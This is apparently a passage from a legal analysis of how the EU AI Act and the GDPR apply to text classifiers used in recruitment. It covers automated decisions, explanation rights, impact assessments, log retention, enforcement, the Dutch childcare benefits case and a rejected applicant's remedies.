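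The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The Article 29 Working Party, which preceded the EDPB, accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 1,000 would find that harder to argue, because at three minutes each it could read them all in 50 hours. The Commission's proposed GDPR Omnibus would relax the contract exception. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, says a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must still let applicants ask for a human review, give their point of view and contest the result.

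In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that a score calculated by one company is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. On that reading, the woman would have had little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA.

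The Court did not say how much influence is enough. In *SCHUFA*, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A recruiter who reverses 3 of a classifier's 700 rejections is in much the same position as the bank, but one who reverses 150 probably is not. SCHUFA calculated its scores as a controller, whereas a vendor that scores CVs only on an employer's instructions is a processor, so the employer would probably remain responsible under Article 22.

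Classifiers outside the AI Act's high-risk list can also make decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that an online platform makes such a decision when its recommender system shows someone particular content, especially if the consequences are serious. A platform that hides job advertisements from some users because of what they write might be an example.

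### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust its output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

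These duties reinforce Article 22, since a trained recruiter with the power to overrule a classifier is more likely to make a real decision. But the AI Act does not generally require a person to review every case. If a classifier passes on 300 of 1,000 CVs and the recruiter reads only those, software alone has rejected the other 700 applicants. Checking a random 50 of the rejected CVs would be sensible oversight under the AI Act, but the remaining 650 rejections would still be fully automated under the GDPR.

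An employer that wants to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR altogether must therefore have someone consider each application, with enough time and information to disagree with the score. It could use the classifier to decide the order in which recruiters read the CVs, provided they read them all, but the classifier would still be high-risk under the AI Act.

### Automated decisions based on sensitive data

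Under Article 22(4), even if one of the three exceptions applies, a fully automated decision may not be based on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The decision-maker must also have suitable safeguards in place.

Article 22(4) of the GDPR is hard to apply to text classifiers, because many CVs reveal a religion or an illness. On a broad reading, any decision a classifier makes after processing the whole CV is based partly on that information. On a narrower reading, the sensitive passage must have influenced the result. The narrower reading fits the wording better, since Article 22(4) refers to what a decision is "based on", while Article 9 prohibits processing as such. The Court has not settled the point. An employer can reduce the risk by removing sensitive passages before scoring, and by checking on a sample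 whether their removal changes the scores.

Separate pass marks for ethnic groups fall under Article 22(4) of the GDPR on either reading. A vendor could argue that Article 4a of the AI Act permits them as a form of bias correction, but the article's deletion rule makes that argument hard to defend.

### Explaining a decision

When a decision is fully automated, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had affected the result and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her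 how different data would have changed the outcome could be.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

An employer that uses a CV classifier could tell an applicant that her CV scored 58, that the pass mark was 60, and that the CV would have scored 66 without the two-year career gap. To get that last score, someone has to run the CV again without the gap. A language model's explanation of its own score can't replace this test, because it may not give the real cause.

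Article 86 of the AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most high-risk uses in Annex III. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

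The rights to an explanation under the GDPR and the AI Act differ mainly in how much human involvement they allow. The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic only for fully automated decisions, while Article 86 of the AI Act also covers cases where a recruiter reads a CV, looks at its score and then rejects the applicant. Without Article 86, an employer could avoid explaining the score by adding a human reviewer.

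Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published a commentary arguing that the new right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. This criticism is fair for fully automated decisions, but the right fills a gap for decisions in which a person takes part, which are probably more common in recruitment.

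The level of detail a deployer must give in its explanation is still unsettled. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An employer that bought its classifier can give such an explanation only with the vendor's help, so it should secure that help in the contract.

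It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the general date on which the AI Act began to apply. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so a deployer can argue that no system is high-risk under Article 86 until then. Because of the exemption for systems already on the market by that date, a private employer that uses one may never owe an explanation under Article 86, in which case applicants would have only the GDPR right.

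The two laws' duties to inform people beforehand mostly overlap. The GDPR requires a privacy notice, and from December 2027 Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people if a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. An employer can meet both duties with one notice.

### Two impact assessments

Both laws require some organisations to assess risks before they start using a system. The table compares the two assessments.

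| | Data protection impact assessment (Article 35 GDPR) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Controllers whose processing is likely to pose a high risk to people | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and all deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
| What it covers | Processing of personal data, with or without AI | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
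| Main contents | Purpose, necessity, risks and safeguards | How and how often the deployer will use the system, the groups affected, likely harms, human oversight and complaints |
| Contact with authorities | Consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains | Notify the market surveillance authority of the results |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

A private furniture company that uses a CV classifier will almost certainly need the data protection assessment but not the fundamental rights assessment. A public hospital that uses the same classifier needs both, although its applicants face the same risk of discrimination. A bank that uses the descriptions of people's card payments to predict whether they will repay a loan also needs both. A very large online platform does not need the fundamental rights assessment for its moderation tool, but the Digital Services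 Act requires it to assess systemic risks. If the platform finds such risks, the EDPB considers a data protection assessment likely to be mandatory.

According to Roccia, Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a conference in June 2026 that an organisation that needs a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act will most likely also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, but that the reverse is not necessarily true.

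The data protection assessment and the fundamental rights assessment overlap, because the first has to cover risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include discrimination as well as privacy. The AI Omnibus has made this work easier to reuse by amending Article 27(4) of the AI Act, which now lets a deployer copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment or refer to them. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must also provide a questionnaire that allows such references.

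The hospital could reuse its description of the data, its analysis of ethnic bias and its security measures. It would probably have to add how often it will use the classifier, who will oversee it, and how applicants can complain. It should also consider rights that have little to do with data. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 fundamental rights that the AI Act identifies and argues that the list is incomplete.

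Some of the necessary facts, such as the classifier's accuracy for different groups, must come from the vendor. Where a data protection impact assessment is required, Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions in carrying it out. This is one of the clearest cases of the two laws reinforcing each other, because employers had no general right to such figures before the AI Act.

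### Collecting less data and covering every group

The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, but the GDPR also requires the data to be "adequate". A dataset with too few minority applicants to build a fair classifier is not adequate for that purpose. The GDPR therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the AI Act's requirement for representative datasets, which can mean collecting more data.

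Suppose a vendor has 100,000 CVs, 3% of them from second-language writers, and needs another 3,000 from that group. It would have to collect about 100,000 more CVs at random, but may need only slightly more than 3,000 if it works with organisations that advise migrants on finding jobs. The second method intrudes on far fewer people and produces better data, so it serves the aims of both laws. The vendor could also measure accuracy for each group as it adds CVs, and stop collecting when accuracy no longer improves.

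To use this method, the vendor has to know who belongs to the targeted group, and a list of second-language writers may reveal their ethnic origin. Article 4a may not cover all the data collected, because it permits the use of sensitive data only to detect and correct bias, not for general training.

The GDPR and the AI Act both require accurate data. For scraped text, the EDPB recommends using reliable sources, recording a date for each item and checking the text before training. A vendor that documents these steps can use the records as evidence under both laws.

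### Logs and documents

The GDPR forbids controllers from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Under Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

The ten-year rule rarely causes a conflict, because documentation can describe a dataset without containing it. A vendor can record that its classifier shortlisted 42 of 200 minority applicants without naming anyone. Test reports need more care because they sometimes quote texts the classifier got wrong, but the vendor can replace those quotations with invented examples.

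Logs usually contain personal data. The six-month minimum for keeping them applies unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The AI Act is better read as making storage necessary for those six months, unless a more specific rule requires earlier deletion. If the GDPR's storage principle always shortened the period, the minimum would be meaningless. After six months, the employer needs its own reason to keep the logs, such as a pending complaint.

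The AI Act doesn't specify most of what a text classifier's log must contain. An entry with the application's code number, the date, the model version, the score and the recruiter's decision would probably be enough to trace what happened. Copying the CV into each entry would create a second store of sensitive data. But if the employer deletes the CVs after three months and the logs after six, nobody will be able to check the scores during the last three months, so it makes sense to keep both for the same period.

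IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a chart of overlaps between the GDPR and other laws, notes that such logs can complicate people's rights to access, correct and erase their data. The right of access covers personal data in logs, so a rejected applicant can ask for her score. The right to erasure does not apply while the employer needs the data to meet a legal obligation. The employer can therefore refuse to delete a required log entry during the six months, but it cannot refuse to delete the applicant's CV on that ground alone.

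Controllers must also keep a general record of their processing under Article 30 of the GDPR. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to exempt companies with up to 1,000 employees from this duty, unless their processing is likely to pose a high risk, Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The Council still has to approve the change. The exemption would probably not help a company that ranks job applicants by software. A company that tests for bias with sensitive data would be unwise to use it, because Article 4a requires the company to give its reasons in the Article 30 record.

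### Who has which role

A company can change its role under the AI Act without changing it under the GDPR, and the reverse.

| Situation | Role under the AI Act | Role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor trains a classifier on CVs it has collected | Provider | Controller of those CVs |
| The vendor runs the classifier for an employer | Vendor: provider. Employer: deployer | Vendor: processor. Employer: controller |
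| The vendor reuses the employer's CVs to improve its product | Provider | Controller for the reuse |
| The employer runs the vendor's software on its own servers | Vendor: provider. Employer: deployer | Vendor: none, if it cannot see the CVs. Employer: controller |
| The employer builds its own classifier | Provider and deployer | Controller |
| The employer turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs | Provider and deployer | Controller |

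In the last case, the employer becomes a provider because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that the chatbot's original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, information about known weaknesses, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to supply any of this if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Many vendors will presumably add that statement to their terms, and the employer would then have all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

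The most common problem is that the vendor must test for bias but the employer holds the data. If the vendor tests its product on applicants' CVs for its own purposes, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis. The employer may not pass on ethnic labels that it collected under Article 4a, and it has no duty to run the test itself.

A single employer may also have too few applicants to detect a gap in selection rates. Suppose 20 employers each receive 400 applications, 40 of them from minority applicants, and the classifier's true selection rates are 30% for the majority and 21% for the minority. An employer that tests alone has about a one-in-four chance of detecting the gap. Together, the employers have 800 minority applicants and are almost certain to detect it. Each employer could send the vendor its totals for each group. The vendor should calculate the gap separately for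 each employer and then average the results, because otherwise a few employers with strict pass marks and many minority applicants could create a gap that the classifier did not cause.

The vendor can encourage this through its instructions. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to follow the instructions, use them to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. An instruction to report totals by sex and age would be easy to justify, but one to collect ethnic data is more doubtful, because the employer, as controller, has to decide for itself whether collecting the data is strictly necessary.

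### When a model contains personal data

If someone asks a vendor to erase her data, the vendor has to delete her CV from its files. Whether it must also change the trained model depends on whether the model contains her data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they break text into fragments and keep only statistical relations between them. In December 2024, the EDPB took a stricter view in *Opinion 28/2024*, treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone can extract those data from it, or obtain them through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to assess this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

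Text classifiers vary a lot on this test:

- A language model that follows an instruction with three real CVs as examples uses those CVs word for word. The vendor can comply by replacing them.
- Some simple classifiers label a new text by comparing it with stored examples. They contain personal data as long as the vendor can trace the examples to people.
- A model that gives each word a weight may include a rare surname that only one applicant had.
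- A small neural network that outputs only "invite" or "reject" is much less likely to reveal anyone's CV, although researchers can sometimes work out whether a given text was in the training data.

A vendor that wants to treat its model as anonymous should test it with such attacks and document the results. Otherwise it may have to retrain the model without the person's data. Retraining a small classifier takes minutes, and the vendor can collect erasure requests and retrain once a month, since the GDPR generally allows a month to respond. Retraining a large language model could cost millions, so developers often try to filter the data from its output instead, although the data remain in the model.

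*Opinion 28/2024* also covers unlawfully trained models. A regulator may order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model. A company that buys the model should make a reasonable check of how the developer trained it. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, although the unlawful training remains an infringement. This exemption gives developers a strong reason to make models anonymous, but it could also let them keep the benefit of data they had no right to use.

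Later proposals have mostly followed the EDPB's approach. The Commission's proposed GDPR exception for incidental sensitive data expressly mentions data that remain in a model, which implies that models can contain such data. The Commission would also give people an unconditional right to opt out of AI training, according to Pažereckaitė and colleagues. noyb reports that the Council's version refers instead to the existing right to object, which applies only in specific cases. Opting out before training would avoid most of the difficulty of erasure, because nobody would have to remove the data from a finished model.

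### The joint guidelines

The joint guidelines from the Commission and the EDPB do not seem to have appeared, even as a draft. In October 2025, the EDPB's news item *109th Plenary meeting* confirmed that work with the AI Office was under way. A month later, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected the guidelines in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026, an EU official promised a draft for consultation "in the coming months" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). Fazlioglu's overview *EU AI Act* (2026), last updated on 28 October, does not mention a draft, and neither does Pliauškaitė's news summary of 3 December.

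The planned topics for the guidelines, known from the June conference, are transparency, the two impact assessments, responsibility along the supply chain, bias detection and automated decisions. Pažereckaitė indicated that the guidelines could allow organisations to cover both assessments in one document. The list does not include retention or erasure, so companies may still have to decide for themselves how long to store a classifier's logs and when to retrain it.

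## Enforcement and remedies for people harmed by discrimination

An employer can delete a classifier's logs after six months without breaching the AI Act or the GDPR. A rejected applicant who later sues for discrimination may need those logs as evidence. Regulators can fine the employer or its vendor, but the fines go to public funds, so she usually has to prove her own case in court to get compensation.

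### Who enforces which law

Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They can demand records, order a company to stop processing data, and fine it. Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act and can also take a system off the market. Equality law relies mainly on courts and tribunals. Each member state also has an equality body, which advises victims and in some countries brings or decides cases.

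The AI Omnibus expanded the supervisory role of the Commission's AI Office. Under the AI Act's amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A vendor that prompts another company's language model to rank CVs remains under a national authority. If the model's maker sold its own CV tool, the AI Office would supervise the maker, but a national authority would still supervise an unrelated employer using the tool.

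An applicant may not know who made the model, so they may complain to the wrong office. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can refer the case to the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will act.

### Equality bodies and Article 77

Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation that companies keep under the Act. The 2024 text let these bodies request it directly from companies, provided they informed the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, they must ask that authority, which has to obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies can still approach a company directly if another law gives them that power.

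If the documents do not settle whether a high-risk system breached fundamental rights, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, for instance with pairs of invented CVs. A vendor is more likely to cooperate with this authority because it can withdraw the vendor's product. But an equality body without powers of its own then depends on how quickly the authority works.

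Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of Annex III systems do not have to produce most of the relevant documentation until December 2027. Equality bodies therefore have little to request so far.

### How large the fines can be

Article 83 of the GDPR and Article 99 of the AI Act set the maximum fines. Each maximum is normally the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover.

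| Breach | Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practice | AI Act | €35 million or 7% |
| Provider's or deployer's duties for high-risk systems | AI Act | €15 million or 3% |
| Unfair processing, unlawful use of sensitive data, or refusing access to data | GDPR | €20 million or 4% |
| Missing impact assessment or incomplete records | GDPR | €10 million or 2% |

The AI Act uses the lower figure instead for small and medium-sized companies. A vendor with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000 for breaching the high-risk rules, while its GDPR ceiling for misusing sensitive data is €20 million. The Omnibus extended the lower ceiling for high-risk breaches to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. Both laws require fines to be proportionate, so a small vendor would rarely come near the GDPR maximum.

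In September 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on when authorities should fine a company. An authority can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. If the breach is minor, the authority will generally issue a reprimand instead, and otherwise there is a strong presumption in favour of a fine. Equality law does not require intent or negligence. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that indirect discrimination depends on a practice's effect, so an employer cannot escape liability by proving that it meant no harm.

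### Breaches of Article 4a

A vendor that collects applicants' ethnic origin for a bias test and then passes the data to an advertising company breaks condition (d) of Article 4a of the AI Act. It loses that article's protection and, unless another exception applies, also breaches the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. The maximum fine for that breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

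Whether the AI Act also punishes the vendor is less obvious. The list of finable duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which shows the text before the Omnibus, starts with the provider's obligations under Article 16. The Omnibus added a breach of Article 25 to the list, but not of Article 4a. There are still three ways in which an authority might impose a fine:

- Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to comply with Article 10, which now refers to the conditions in Article 4a(1). From December 2027, breaking them can therefore cost the provider of a CV classifier up to €15 million or 3%.
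- The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to the same amount for infringing any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. This could cover a very large platform that misuses sensitive data while testing its moderation tool.
- For everyone else, such as an employer testing a classifier it bought, the answer depends on national law. Article 99(1), reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, tells member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act.

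An employer could argue that Article 4a is only a permission, so someone who ignores its conditions loses the permission and breaches the GDPR but does not infringe the AI Act. This argument is plausible for the second paragraph of Article 4a. It is weaker for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 10 makes the conditions part of their obligations.

Conversely, if applicants validly consented to the transfer, the vendor may have complied with Article 9 of the GDPR but still have broken the AI Act's high-risk rules.

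Article 50 of the EU Charter protects people and companies from being punished twice for the same offence. In *bpost* (C-117/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that two authorities may still penalise the same conduct if the two laws pursue distinct aims, the rules make the duplication foreseeable, and the authorities coordinate and keep the combined penalty proportionate. Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to take account of fines already imposed under other laws for the same activity.

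A second fine for the vendor's transfer would be open to challenge under this test. The conditions in Article 4a exist largely to satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR, so it is hard to argue that the two fines serve different aims. A data protection authority is more likely to act than a market surveillance authority, since the EDPB and EDPS consider data protection authorities primarily responsible for Article 4a. But if the vendor also failed to examine its training data for bias, a market surveillance authority could fine it for that separate conduct.

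### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The best-known use of data protection law against discrimination concerned the Dutch tax office. Between 2004 and 2019 the office stopped many parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of very small mistakes. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), people lost their homes, marriages broke up, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The tax office admitted that it had subjected 11,000 people to extra checks because they had a second nationality.

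Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, warned in a 2017 memo that stopping the benefits was illegal and that some parents should receive compensation. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), officials discussed the memo but did nothing, and it became public only in 2020, after questions from members of parliament.

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported on how the tax office had used nationality. *Dutch government to pay million Euro fine over racist data discrimination*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes three uses:

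- Officials took dual nationality into account when deciding whether a parent was entitled to the benefit.
- They used nationality as a sign of suspicion when looking for organised fraud.
- An automated system that scored applications for risk treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

The authority found that the tax office did not need data on Dutch citizens' second nationality for any of these purposes. The tax office should have deleted the data in January 2014. In May 2018, its systems still held this data on more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

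At the end of 2020, a parliamentary inquiry found serious injustice, and the cabinet resigned a few weeks later. In December 2021, the data protection authority announced a fine of €2.75 million. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* reports that the regulator departed from its policy, which normally limited fines to €1 million per breach, because the violations were so serious.

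Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the fine under Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires lawful and fair processing, and Article 6(1)(e), which allows processing necessary for a public task. Article 9 was not a basis for the fine because nationality is not special-category data. The tax office failed the necessity test because it could assess claims without the nationality data. The Dutch data protection authority also called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, so it treated discrimination as a form of unfair processing.

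This reasoning can apply to characteristics that neither list covers. Directive 2000/43 on racial and ethnic equality expressly excludes different treatment based on nationality, although a claimant could argue that nationality served as a proxy for ethnic origin. A data protection authority could use the same fairness principle against a classifier that penalises a dialect, without first deciding whether dialect reveals ethnic origin.

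In April 2022 the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million, this time for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation had found that staff were told to use people's nationality and appearance to judge the risk of fraud. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* lists six violations, but calls none of them discrimination. The largest part of the fine, €1 million, was for processing the data without a statutory basis. Other parts were for wrong or outdated information, poor security and excessive storage. Such breaches are easier to prove than a difference in treatment between groups, which may be why an authority would choose them.

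The parents' compensation came from a separate government scheme, which pays up to €30,000 per affected household, according to Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*. By October 2024 the government had recognised almost 38,000 victims. If each received €30,000, the total would be about €1.1 billion, some 400 times the 2021 fine.

Poor records also made it difficult to decide who was a victim. Officials assumed that the tax office's records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received a letter. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that about 20,000 people had wrongly received compensation. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not reach a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file (NL Times, 2026).

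### Later cases

The Dutch student grants agency faced similar findings. According to a March 2024 headline on NL Times' *childcare allowance affair* page, the agency indirectly discriminated against students. In November 2024, NL Times' *benefits scandal* page reported that the government would refund more than 10,000 of them. This case is closer to the usual problem with classifiers than the childcare case is, because none of the agency's selection criteria mentions ethnic origin, but they could act as proxies for it.

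On 21 July 2026, the French data protection authority (CNIL) fined the consultancy Extia €300,000 for mishandling requests to erase data, according to CNIL's *Failure to respect the rights of individuals* (2026). The case concerned job applicants, though not discrimination. Extia had left 12 requests from applicants and former employees unprocessed, had not told 166 people the outcome, and had told 27 others late. It pointed out that it deleted data automatically, but CNIL held that it still had to inform the applicants, according to MLex's *Extia faces €300,000 French GDPR fine over erasure-request failures* (2026).

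Fines for discrimination by a text classifier are much harder to find. Ruohonen notes that even violations of the ban on processing sensitive data rank low among the reasons for GDPR fines, and suggests that the ban's many exceptions may partly explain this.

### What a rejected applicant can do

Suppose a woman who writes in her second language applies for a warehouse job. A classifier scores her CV at 58, below the pass mark of 60, and nobody reads her application. She suspects the classifier lowered her score because of small grammatical mistakes.

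An applicant rejected by software alone can begin with a GDPR access request. The employer normally has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. She should receive her data, her score and, because the decision was fully automated, an explanation of its logic. If the employer refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority, which must investigate but need not impose a fine. Her request does not entitle her to group totals for other applicants, because these are not her personal data.

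Article 82 of the GDPR entitles a rejected job applicant to compensation if a breach of the regulation caused her damage. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that she must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not be serious. She may be able to claim for distress, but a claim for losing the chance of the job is harder because that chance may have been small. If 300 people were shortlisted for a single vacancy, each had on average a 1-in-300 chance of being hired.

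She can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision on her case or to compensation. From December 2027 she may be able to request an explanation under Article 86. That article is not on the EU's list of duties that carry fines, so the penalty for an employer that ignores her request depends on national law.

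Equality law offers a rejected job applicant the most direct remedy. In *Draehmpaehl* (C-180/95, 1997), a sex discrimination case, the Court of Justice held that an applicant does not have to prove fault. It allowed compensation to be capped at three months' salary only if the employer proves that the applicant would not have got the job even without the discrimination. An applicant can therefore receive some compensation without showing that she was the best candidate.

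### The burden of proof

Under the equality directives, an applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. Here the facts must suggest that the classifier puts people of her ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The employer would struggle to justify that disadvantage for a warehouse job.

Claimants struggle to reach the point at which the burden of proof shifts. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank that refuses loans automatically on its website. The customer cannot see why the bank refused her or whether it refuses women more often than men, and the bank itself may not know.

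In *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), the Court held that an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove that it was not discriminating once a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees. An opaque classifier resembles that pay system, but a rejected applicant has no comparable averages to present. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), an unsuccessful applicant asked a German company whom it had hired instead. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

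A trade union could help a rejected applicant find further evidence. Suppose it knows that ten of its members from the same minority applied and that all ten failed. If the classifier had passed them at the general rate of 30%, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. Ten rejections among strangers who found each other online afterwards would be much weaker evidence, because applicants who passed had no reason to join the group.

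She could also resubmit her CV with the grammar corrected. If the score rises to 66, she has shown that the classifier reacts to the errors, but not that it disadvantages her ethnic group. For that, she would need evidence that members of the group make such errors more often, which a linguist might be able to provide.

### When the group results do not exist

A rejected applicant's most useful evidence would be the pass rate for each group, for example 12% for minority applicants and 32% for everyone else. The employer may never have calculated these rates, since deployers have no duty to test for bias. If it did test, it may have kept only anonymous totals, which the AI Act gives the applicant no right to see.

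A lack of test results hurts whichever side bears the burden of proof. Once other facts have shifted the burden to the employer, an employer that never measured its results will struggle to show that the classifier treated the groups alike. Employers might still conclude that it is safer not to test, since a documented gap of 20 percentage points could establish a presumption of discrimination. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating an unexplained failure to test as one of the facts that support the presumption, which would modestly extend *Meister*.

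Time limits add to the problem. Germany's equal treatment act, as passed in 2006, gave rejected applicants two months to claim compensation, but an employer may take three months to answer a complex access request. An applicant should therefore ask the employer at once to preserve her CV, the score and the logs. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents, but it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act.

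An equality body may have a better chance of winning a discrimination case than an individual applicant. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, it can obtain the vendor's accuracy figures for each group, if the vendor has produced them, and compare them with complaints from several applicants. In *Feryn* (C-54/07, 2008), the Court accepted that a Belgian equality body could sue an employer that had publicly refused to hire immigrants, even though no individual victim had come forward. However, the member state has to allow such actions, and the Act's confidentiality rules may limit how the body uses a vendor's documents in court.

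The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems to people claiming damages. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national rules of civil procedure determine whether a claimant can obtain the vendor's test results.

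## Three text classifiers taken through both laws

A vendor's test results can help a rejected applicant in court only if the vendor ran the tests and kept the results, and vendors decide whether to do so while they build the product. The developers of the three classifiers below face the same questions in the same order: what the system is for, what its risk level is under the AI Act, what sensitive data its texts contain, which exception allows the use of that data, how to test for bias, and which documents to keep.

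### A CV-ranking tool built on a general language model

A small software firm sells employers a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 for how well it fits a job description. The firm sends each CV, with an instruction, to a language model that another company runs, and has trained no model of its own. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) divide this kind of product into five stages. The software extracts details from the CV, converts them into vectors, scores the match with the job and draws up a shortlist, and then a recruiter makes the final decision.

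The tool is high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes a nearly identical product that names the "top 5 candidates" or labels people "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters may overrule that product, but the Commission still considers it high-risk because its ranking is a primary input for their decisions. No exemption applies because scoring someone's suitability for a job is profiling.

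Vendors often add other features to a ranking tool, and the draft treats these quite differently.

| Feature | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Puts details from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It organises information without assessing anyone |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and skills | Exempt | The recruiter has already set the requirements |
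| Decides for itself which skills the job requires | High-risk | The requirements affect who can get the job |
| Searches professional websites and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It influences whom recruiters consider |
| Scores applicants' written answers for language and content | High-risk | The score affects who gets an interview |
| Flags career gaps or controversial posts in a background check | High-risk | It profiles applicants |
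| Suggests improvements to a CV, for the applicant only | Not in Annex III | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

The difference between the searchable database and the shortlist is small. A recruiter can search either one for accountants with five years' experience, and a database that sorts its results by relevance is already ranking people. A vendor that wants the exemption should list matches in a neutral order, such as by application date. The database also loses its exemption if it feeds the ranking tool, because the two then count as one system.

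A feature's risk level under the AI Act does not reliably indicate how sensitive its data is. The Commission exempts interview schedulers from the high-risk category, even one that lets applicants request a sign-language interpreter, which reveals health data. The employer can rely on the GDPR's employment law exception to process that request, but has no equally good exception for the church choirs, union posts and illnesses mentioned in CVs.

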